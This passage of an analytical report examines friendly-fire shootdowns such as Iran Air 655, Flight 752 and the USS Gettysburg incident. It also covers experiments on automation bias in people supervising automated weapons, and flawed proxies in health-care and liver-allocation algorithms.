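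Each of these points is reasonable on its own, but weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose Rogers began 90 percent sure that the aircraft was hostile, and that four facts were each three times as likely for an airliner as for an attacker: the civilian code, the climb, the position inside an airline corridor and the lack of radar signals. Any one of them would lower the probability only to 75 percent. If they were independent, all four would lower it to 10 percent. They weren't fully independent, since an attacker posing as an airliner would imitate several at once, so the combined effect would be smaller. But if, as Crowe implied, no evidence Rogers could have received in time would have changed the decision, then the default label effectively determined it.

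Crowe also held the aircraft's failure to answer warnings against it. According to Cox, the cruiser sent seven warnings on the military distress frequency, three on the international distress frequency and none on the air traffic control frequencies, which the pilot was using for much of the flight. Nobody knows whether the pilot heard any of the warnings.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently and recommended no discipline. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its gunboats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into the middle of it. Cox adds that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters against standing orders, which the Navy at first kept out of the public version. Some other officers thought that Rogers's aggressiveness had created the emergency, which would make him partly responsible for the shortage of time.

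### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenses prepared for retaliation. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died. The unit was using a Tor, a Russian-made system that carries its radar and short-range missiles on one vehicle.

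In their final report of March 2021, Iran's accident investigators blamed a chain of errors. The crew hadn't realigned the vehicle with north after moving it, so the directions on its screen were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to a command center, but the message didn't get through, and the operator fired without the permission the rules required. Shortly after the crash, a Revolutionary Guards commander had said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

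An error of 107 degrees would place an aircraft ten kilometers away about sixteen kilometers from its true position. But it would change only direction, so the aircraft's distance, altitude, speed and rate of climb would still have been correct, and a steady climb is odd for a cruise missile closing on its target. The misalignment can explain why the airliner appeared in the wrong place, but not why the operator ignored the other evidence or fired without permission.

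Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, appointed a forensic team that disputed how much of the shootdown the misalignment explained. In June 2021 the team reported finding no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. It criticized Iran for offering little evidence for its account and held senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open to airliners while air defenses were on alert. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers even if the missile crew had made the same mistakes.

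### USS Gettysburg

On the night of December 21, 2024, jets from the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, struck back sooner than the Americans expected. The carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

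Then, as American jets returned to the carrier, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s within about a minute. The first crew ejected before the missile destroyed their aircraft. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

The Navy published its command investigation on December 4, 2025. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and nearly every source of information that could have corrected them was impaired. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently. Link 16, the network through which aircraft report their own positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.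 The watch was also changing, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and people aboard thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The crew members on duty didn't know that the IFF equipment was faulty, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. If equipment often misses replies from friendly aircraft, a missing reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. In the earlier IFF example, 2 percent of friendly aircraft failed to answer, and a silent aircraft was 72 percent likely to be hostile. If the equipment had missed 30 percent of friendly replies instead, the probability would have been about 15 percent, but a crew that didn't know about the fault would still have treated the missing reply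 as strong evidence.

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes a safeguard that should have prevented the launch. The ship automatically sends a coded IFF query before any shot and can't fire if the target answers correctly. But if the equipment loses the reply, the safeguard allows the launch, just as it would against an enemy.

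According to Eyer, software faults that nobody had disclosed to the ship were delaying IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare messages. Eyer says one operator recognized a jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer relied on unnamed informants and wrote before the Navy released its findings. Later statements by Navy officials support some of this account. They said that the IFF problem also affected other ships and that they had spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is hard to accept, since the same article describes the IFF and radar malfunctions.

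The investigators still placed most of the blame on the captain who decided to fire. They called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said people at several levels could have prevented it. People across the carrier's group had enough information and time to intervene but didn't speak up forcefully, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Someone had radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle for the group didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, although there was only about a minute in which even a prompt order could have prevented the second launch.

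Poor preparation made a quick correction less likely. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and a shortage of refueling ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. The cruiser's crew hadn't helped plan the strikes, and some didn't understand when the jets would return. The inquiry also criticized people for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

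### The losses of 2026 and the claim about AI

Two more incidents happened during the war with Iran, and neither has a published inquiry. On March 2, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses and said the cause was under investigation.

Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The War Zone (2026) couldn't confirm this but found it plausible, because all six crew members survived and large ground-launched missiles usually do more damage. In December, the Associated Press article *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air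 defenses. The two accounts may be compatible, since a country's air defenses can include its fighters.

On December 4, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after its pilot ejected. Two days later, Central Command gave the preliminary cause as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) cites people familiar with the incident who believe the other aircraft was also an F-16 and that both were defending ships and American forces against Iranian missiles and drones. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. A full investigation was still under way.

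Some press commentary has treated such losses as evidence that AI is dangerous. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared three days after the F-15Es went down and shortly after a dispute between the defense secretary and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. The article suggests that a Patriot was probably responsible but says the public may never learn whether the cause was software or human error, and it doesn't identify any AI system involved.

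The evidence so far points to pilots rather than software. If the Wall Street Journal is right, a pilot shot down the F-15Es, and a pilot probably fired on the F-16 as well. An inquiry could still find that software misled either pilot, but nobody has reported that.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that mistakes in a computer's picture of the airspace can lead people to fire at the wrong aircraft. The reused track number on Vincennes is a good example, and so are the delayed messages on Gettysburg if Eyer is right. The published accounts describe both as faults in ordinary tracking and messaging software, and none mentions a system that learned from data.

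### Which causes recur

This table compares the cases, with the two Patriot shootdowns included:

| Case | Classification error | Identification failure | Missing shared picture | Time pressure | Expectation of attack | Automatic firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Airliner taken for F-14 | Military code from another aircraft | Sides kept its judgment to itself | Under 5 minutes | Yes | No |
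| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Jet taken for anti-radiation missile | No IFF reply | No data link | A minute or less | Yes | No, crew fired |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Jet never recognized as friendly | Units shared the same error | Seconds | Yes | Disputed |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Airliner taken for cruise missile | Airliner not recognized | No contact with command | Ten seconds, according to Iran | Yes | No |
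| Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets taken for cruise missiles | IFF faults | Link 16 faults, weak radio warnings | Enough time, according to investigators | Yes | No |
| Kuwait F-15Es, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Attack under way | None reported |
| F-16 near Iran, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Recent attacks | None reported |

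All the causes except automatic firing appear in cases where a person chose to shoot. Requiring human approval would therefore not have prevented most of these losses, because the people who approved the shots believed the errors on their screens or in their crews' reports. But the cases can't show what would happen without any automation, because every crew in the completed inquiries relied on computers to build its picture of the airspace, and fighter pilots use radar and computers too.

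In at least two cases, someone nearby had already judged the aircraft correctly. Carlson did so on Sides. According to Eyer, someone on the Truman announced over the air defense radio that the jet was friendly, but not persistently enough for the cruiser's crew to notice. A habit of speaking up and a reliable way to interrupt a launch would have helped more than better sensors.

The expectation of attack is harder to remove because it is often correct. Gettysburg's crew had been fending off real missiles and drones that night, so it made sense for them to treat an unknown track as more likely than usual to be hostile. Their mistake was to keep doing so after the attack had died down and friendly jets were returning.

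### Judging decisions after the fact

The American inquiries of 1988 and 2025 reached opposite verdicts partly because they applied different standards. Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time", while the Gettysburg investigators judged that ship's captain by "the totality of information available". Rogers would have looked much worse under the Gettysburg standard, since his ship's own sensors showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. The captain of Gettysburg might have looked better under Crowe's standard, because the crew had reported incoming missiles.

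Judging captains only by what they believed excuses whoever let them believe it, but judging them by all the information available invites hindsight. Investigators know which of the many reports turned out to matter and can study them for months. Those who found that Gettysburg's watch team had enough time may be right, but they already knew that the targets were American.

Investigators may also have a stake in the result. Crowe had told the public that Flight 655 was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's report contradicted all of this, so the investigators were willing to correct a senior officer. But Crowe then reviewed the inquiry, and a memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure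 of someone whose name is redacted in the released copy. After the shootdown of Flight 752, Iran investigated its own forces, while Canada investigated on behalf of the victims' families.

The Navy redacted the names and punishments from the Gettysburg report, so it is hard to tell whether the people responsible for the software and training were blamed. Eyer had warned that the Navy tends to sacrifice the captain and avoid harder questions. The report doesn't entirely fit that pattern, because it criticizes people at several levels, and the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote in his endorsement that he had failed to assess the group's total risk.

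A larger problem is that these reports cover only failures. Suppose five mistaken shootdowns all happened on nights when a ship's IFF equipment was faulty. The case reports would be the same whether the equipment was faulty on 5 percent of all nights or on 90 percent. At 5 percent, the chance of that pattern arising by coincidence would be about three in ten million, so the faults would almost certainly matter. At 90 percent, the chance would be 59 percent, and the pattern would be almost no evidence that they did.

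Near misses are also easy to overlook. Central Command's first statement about Gettysburg mentioned only the jet that the ship shot down. In February 2024, a German warship's crew made the same kind of mistake when they targeted an American drone over the Red Sea. Only a technical malfunction in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching the drone, according to Business Insider, so there was no wreck to investigate.

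By the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, according to Marine Corps Times. That count doesn't include the friendly aircraft that crews saw as "unknown" and correctly left alone. Investigators used recorded data from Vincennes to establish that Flight 655 was climbing. If the Navy kept similar recordings from uneventful nights, it could count how often crews faced a misleading picture and held fire.

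## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can count how often people catch a machine's mistakes. They ask people to work with a machine whose advice is sometimes wrong and record whether each person notices the errors. For air defense, the practical question is whether a human on the loop, who can stop a shot but doesn't have to approve it, would stop a bad one in time.

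### Noticing, deciding and acting in time

To stop a bad engagement, an operator has to notice that something is wrong with the track, decide correctly to intervene, and give the order before the interceptor arrives. The chance of doing all three is

$$P = P_{\text{notice}} \times P_{\text{decide}} \times P_{\text{act}}$$

where each term is the chance of completing that step after completing the ones before it. An operator who is 90 percent reliable at each step stops only 73 percent of bad engagements. Stopping 80 percent takes about 93 percent reliability at every step. Someone who notices only half of the false tracks can't stop more than half of them, however good their judgment is.

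A supervisor who gets the first two steps right can still run out of time. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, gives rough times for a Patriot engagement: 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the track, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load data into the missile. The crew therefore needs 50 to 100 seconds before it can fire. In 2003 the shortest-range Iraqi missiles left about 90 seconds for detection and engagement combined, so a crew that took the full 60 seconds to verify and identify the track would have fired too late.

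### People who receive wrong advice

Most experiments study the deciding step. They test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. Some also test for the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it.

The largest of these experiments had 9,000 participants, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Each participant completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In each real round, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their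 answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this.

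That may be true, but changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when tossing a coin would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to an adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who disregards what they saw.

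In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with people closer to the job. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

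Those percentages understate the problem, because the totals seem to include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues analyzed the trials with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They estimated that wrong advice changed cadets' answers 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians' answers 18.2 percent of the time (15.0 to 21.3).

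The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. The number of trials makes this doubtful. The cadets should have completed about 524 easier trials with AI advice ($236 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9}$, since four of the nine conditions used an AI with a given level of testing and a right or wrong answer), and the paper counts 516. The total therefore seems to include nearly all such trials, even those where correct advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a right answer would then count as rejecting good advice.

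It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They weren't randomly assigned to West Point, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were better at recognizing the aircraft, getting 77 percent correct during practice compared with 52 percent. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores but not for every other difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

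Older experiments tested aids that predate today's AI, so their exact error rates are mainly of historical interest. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training in redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Each student used a printed table to choose a missile for a new target twice, once with the computer's ranked suggestions and once without. For half of the students, the top suggestion was wrong because the computer couldn't take into account a piece of intelligence.

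The suggestions made the students faster, and the effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.374, meaning the aid explained about 37 percent of the variation in decision time that other factors didn't). They didn't make the students significantly more accurate overall. Students given a wrong suggestion made more mistakes than students given a right one (p = 0.024), even though they had the information they needed to reject it.

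Errors in automation also affect professionals. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that air traffic controllers spotted potential collisions better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but that their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. Cummings and Guerlain describe a similar result in a study of pilots in icing conditions. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse.

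### Attention, trust and practice

Three mechanisms could make supervision worse in service than in these short experiments.

Attention fades when alarms are rare. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defense center described a Patriot operator's day to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Watching for something that almost never happens is tiring, and checking seems to achieve nothing. If one alarm in 500 is false and each check takes 20 seconds, an operator finds one error in nearly three hours of checking. The aircraft identification experiments can't measure this loss of attention, because the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes.

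Too much activity can also make operators lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested experienced Navy tactical officers in intense simulated scenarios near a coast and found that they periodically lost it. A supervisor who has been watching passively also has to rebuild that grasp before intervening. According to Hawley, considerable evidence shows that such supervisors are slower to detect a problem and to take over.

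People trust an automated aid more when it has been reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Relying on a good aid is reasonable, but an aid that works well in one setting may work badly in another. Suppose a system classifies 99 percent of missiles correctly but only half of the aircraft that fly like missiles. In drills with 98 missiles for every two such aircraft, it will get 98 percent right. If half the tracks in a war are such aircraft, it will get less than 75 percent right, and a crew trained on those drills will have no reason to expect the drop.

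Skill decays without practice. Hawley notes that airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls lose some of their ability to fly by hand. Simulators help, but the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are hard to rehearse. The Army also moved Patriot crews out of hands-on jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley adds in a 2007 report that drills can make crews feel ready for combat when they have only mastered the routines. This evidence comes from interviews, documents and observation of training, so it is weaker than an experiment on how quickly a crew's skill declines.

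### When a veto does more good than harm

A supervisor who can veto mistaken shots can also veto correct ones. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, there were nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft that appeared as missiles. Suppose an operator has an 80 percent chance of vetoing a shot at each aircraft and a 5 percent chance of vetoing a shot at each missile, and the battery destroys everything else. On average, the operator spares $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ aircraft and lets $9 \times 0.05 = 0.45$ missiles through.

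As before, $F$ is the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft and $H$ the harm of letting an attacker through. The veto does more good than harm if $1.6F > 0.45H$, which means letting an attacker through must be less than about 3.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft.

The operator could also veto more or less readily. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, treats the evidence about each track as a score. Real and false tracks have overlapping ranges of scores, and the operator vetoes every track beyond some cutoff. Moving the cutoff changes both kinds of error at once. The three operators who use the veto in this table are equally good at telling real tracks from false ones and differ only in where they put the cutoff:

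| Use of the veto | False tracks vetoed | Real tracks vetoed | Aircraft spared | Missiles let through | Best of the four if $H/F$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | Above 12 |
| Rarely | 56% | 1% | 1.12 | 0.09 | 1.3 to 12 |
| Sometimes | 80% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Readily | 95% | 20% | 1.9 | 1.8 | Below 0.2 |

An experiment can measure the middle columns but not the last one, which depends on how a commander weighs the two losses. Bertuccelli suggests that a missed missile could kill thousands of people and a mistaken launch fewer than ten. At that ratio, nobody should ever use the veto. This could explain why crews who knew about false targets still chose automatic mode, a question Bertuccelli also raises. But thousands of deaths is a worst case. For a conventional missile heading for a thinly occupied base, the ratio could easily be below 3.6.

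The mix of tracks matters as much as the weights. If 900 real missiles had arrived along with the same two aircraft, the operator who vetoes 5 percent of real tracks would have let 45 missiles through to spare 1.6 aircraft. In general, if a share $f$ of the tracks is false, this operator does more good than harm when

$$\frac{f}{1-f} > \frac{H}{16F}$$

False tracks have to make up more than about 6 percent of the total if the weights are equal, and more than 38 percent if a missile is ten times as bad.

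### Hawley's pessimism and the case for automation

Hawley concluded that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably is in many respects unreasonable. Hawley argues that the software handles ambiguous cases too badly to be left alone, so designers leave those cases to a person. But that person has been watching passively, trusts the system because it is usually right, and has had little practice at taking over. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation that works without help.

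On this view, an official requirement for human control may achieve very little. Hawley complains that developers and commanders claimed to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He says that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

Some of the evidence from 2003 is more encouraging. Crews reportedly saw hundreds of false missile tracks and must have rejected nearly all of them. That probably overstates how well the crews did, since many of the tracks may not have appeared to threaten anything the battery was defending. But people did sometimes catch the machine's mistakes, mostly when they had time and a reason to be suspicious.

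Hawley still accepts that a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that crews can trust a system too little as well as too much. The calculation with 900 missiles supports this, because even a 5 percent rate of wrong vetoes does great damage when nearly every track is real.

The case for automation is compatible with the case against relying on supervisors. Automatic fire makes sense when many missiles arrive at once and few friendly aircraft are flying, but much less sense when missiles come one at a time and many friendly aircraft are flying. The hard case is a mixed attack of drones and missiles while friendly jets are returning, because the crew then needs both speed and careful identification.

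Some organizations sustain the alertness that supervision needs. Hawley names air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where people expect surprises and look for small errors before they grow. These groups have often had to build a culture that conflicts with that of the larger organization around them. In 2017 Hawley judged that Army units operating Patriot did not meet the standard these groups set.

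### Comparing ways to share control

Designers can change what the supervisor has to do, and when. The evidence for most of the options is thin.

The best-studied choice is whether the system waits for a person's approval (consent) or goes ahead unless someone objects (veto). In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones, with three people on each of four designs. In three of the designs, the operator armed and fired the weapons. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired them after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto. Messages during the simulation sometimes removed a target from the list, so firing at it became an error.

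The operators destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. Those with the veto design made more of these errors than those with two of the other designs, even though they seemed to understand current events best. Cummings and Mitchell take this as evidence of automation bias and warn against veto designs where a mistaken launch would do great harm. But operators with the most basic display, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more errors than those two groups. The differences between designs weren't statistically significant, and with only three people per design, a difference would have had to be very large to reach significance.

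Two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues, which Cummings and Mitchell summarize, also had conflicting results. In the first, performance was best when the system needed the operator's consent to act, and in the second, requiring consent made no difference. The stronger argument for requiring consent is that a distracted operator can't cause a mistaken launch by doing nothing. But doing nothing can let a threat through, so the choice should depend on which error is worse and which is more likely.

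That reasoning favors setting the computer's authority by type of threat, as the Army did after 2003 when it required manual control against aircraft. None of these experiments tested such a rule, and it wouldn't protect an aircraft that the computer mistakes for a missile. A rule could instead depend on the situation, allowing automatic fire only when many missiles arrive at once or when controllers have cleared friendly aircraft from the area.

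Delaying the launch gives the operator more time and the radar more data. Suppose a ten-second delay raises the share of false tracks vetoed from 80 to 90 percent but lets 3 percent of real missiles get through. In the Iraq example, the delay spares another 0.2 aircraft and lets another 0.27 missiles through, so it is worthwhile only if shooting down an aircraft is at least 1.35 times as bad as letting a missile through. Commanders in 2003 wanted a second look when they put launchers on standby, but the order that took the launchers off standby also fired the missiles, so any delay needs a separate step in which someone approves the target.

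Another option is to show operators how uncertain the system is. In the drone experiment, one display highlighted the busy periods the computer predicted. Predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but they looked the same on the display. Under pressure, operators treated them all as equally likely and performed worse than operators with no predictions. This is evidence against hiding uncertainty, though Cummings and Mitchell didn't test a display that showed it.

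The West Point cadets did respond to information about reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. The matched civilians barely distinguished between the two descriptions. The labels had no connection to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to them couldn't improve anyone's score. In a fielded system, a label based on real test results could improve operators' decisions.

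The remaining approach is to add what Hawley calls "decision leverage points" to the automatic sequence, where the crew can influence how the system engages without switching the automation off. Cummings and Guerlain offer a way to look for these points. They draw a decision as a ladder of steps, list what a person needs to know at each one, and mark the knowledge that automation would skip. For the Tomahawk, this led them to automate the search for missiles that could reach a new target and let the operator choose among them without a recommendation. A similar analysis of Patriot might put a check where the computer first labels a track as a missile, earlier than a veto just before launch. None of these studies compared crews with and without such a check.

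### From the laboratory to crews under fire

Laboratory experiments are more likely to predict the direction of an effect in the field than its size. Students, civilians, cadets, controllers and pilots all made some errors because of wrong advice, so trained missile crews probably do too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concluded that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. But if cadets had an error rate of 8 percent, a Patriot crew wouldn't necessarily accept 8 percent of false tracks.

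The experiments were easier than combat in several ways. The cadets formed their own judgment before they saw any advice, which encourages independent thinking, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's label from the start. The cadets could also check the answer by looking at a picture, while a missile crew sees a symbol and some numbers from the same system that may be wrong. Nobody in the experiments had to fear being killed if they hesitated.

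In other ways, real crews have advantages that are missing from an experiment on one person with an unfamiliar aid. They know their equipment, can question each other, and may have a radio link to someone with a better view. They can also learn from particular failures, as Patriot crews did after 2003.

The experiments with AI advice also tested only one kind of automation bias, accepting a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. In air defense, an operator would make this error by missing an attacker whose track never triggered an alarm.

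A more realistic test would put serving crews through full shifts in a simulator, with rare false tracks that nobody had warned them about. This would be expensive, because measuring a veto rate of around 80 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 false tracks. At one per eight-hour shift, each design would need about 480 hours of simulation.

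## Evidence from AI research on specifying allocation objectives

People who supervise an automated defense catch only some of its mistakes, so its prioritization rule needs to be good from the start. Militaries keep most of their rules secret, but researchers have studied software that rations other scarce things, such as donor organs and places in care programs, and found many of the same faults. Hospitals, regulators and AI companies have tried several remedies.

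### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex illnesses, and many use commercial software to choose who gets the limited places. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software scored patients by their predicted health care costs, which tended to be lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care.

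Suppose a program admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000 a year. If white patients cost $4,000 for each chronic illness and Black patients cost $3,200, a white patient qualifies with five illnesses and a Black patient needs seven.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. The planner who counted missile values in the town-and-village example likewise did well on a proxy but badly on what it stood for.

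When the researchers changed an algorithm's target to include more than future cost, bias fell by 84 percent, according to Government Technology. New York regulators soon wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, asking it to prove that the algorithm wasn't biased or stop using it, as Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reported. The research covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasizes, though Obermeyer and colleagues considered the algorithm typical of the industry.

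A hospital may be able to detect a bad proxy without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool for this on 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. The tool compared three possible targets (chronic illnesses, avoidable costs and total costs) and could identify the least biased. But someone had to include a better target in the comparison, and a military that records only how many missiles it destroys would not have one.

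### The years a liver score leaves out

Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has used a formula to offer many donated livers to patients across the country. The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. For each liver, the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score estimates how much life the patient would gain over the next five years:

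$$\text{benefit} = \int_0^5 \big[S_1(t) - S_0(t)\big]\,dt$$

Here $S_1(t)$ is the chance that the patient is alive after $t$ years with the transplant, and $S_0(t)$ is the chance without it.

Counting only five years of survival leaves out most of what a young patient gains from a liver transplant. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 more year without and 12 with. The transplant gives the younger patient 32 extra years and the older one 11. But over five years, both might average about 4.5 years with a transplant, since some patients die early. The counted gain is then only 1.5 years for the younger patient and 3.5 for the older one, so the older patient gets the liver.

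Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the 4.5-year figure applies to most groups of patients. The score therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Its designers chose a five-year cap because longer follow-up data weren't readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned them that the cap would disadvantage young patients.

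Unlike villages omitted from a map, the younger patients are on the list, but the formula leaves out most of their future. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that they were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. That alone could mean they were less ill, but Narayanan and colleagues quote Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that patients under 45 couldn't score high enough to get priority however ill they were.

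NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that the system was saving lives, and its monitoring gives this some support. The *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 6 and 12 percent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10 to 11 percent before the scheme. This uneven improvement may not be due to the score, because the NHS switched from regional to national sharing of livers at the same time.

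Whether the cap is a fault depends on the scheme's goal. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals: treating the sickest first, getting the most years from each liver, and giving each liver to the person who gains the most from it. The NHS chose the last. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme should increase the years of life gained and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Favoring whoever would die soonest makes sense if preventing deaths on the list matters most, but the score is misaligned if years of life matter most.

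The score's treatment of cancer is harder to defend. It predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. The designers had built separate models for the two groups from different data, which may explain the error. For most of the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score, and NHS Blood and Transplant revised it in 2022. A commenter on Narayanan and colleagues' article cited a published reply in which Raj and colleagues argued that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants. That might justify giving some of them lower priority, but it doesn't mean that having cancer predicts better survival.

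Changes to allocation schemes can also affect patients by accident. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes changed the number of liver patients who appeared when the computer looked for a match. NHS Blood and Transplant had neither expected nor tested this change, and removed it eight days later.

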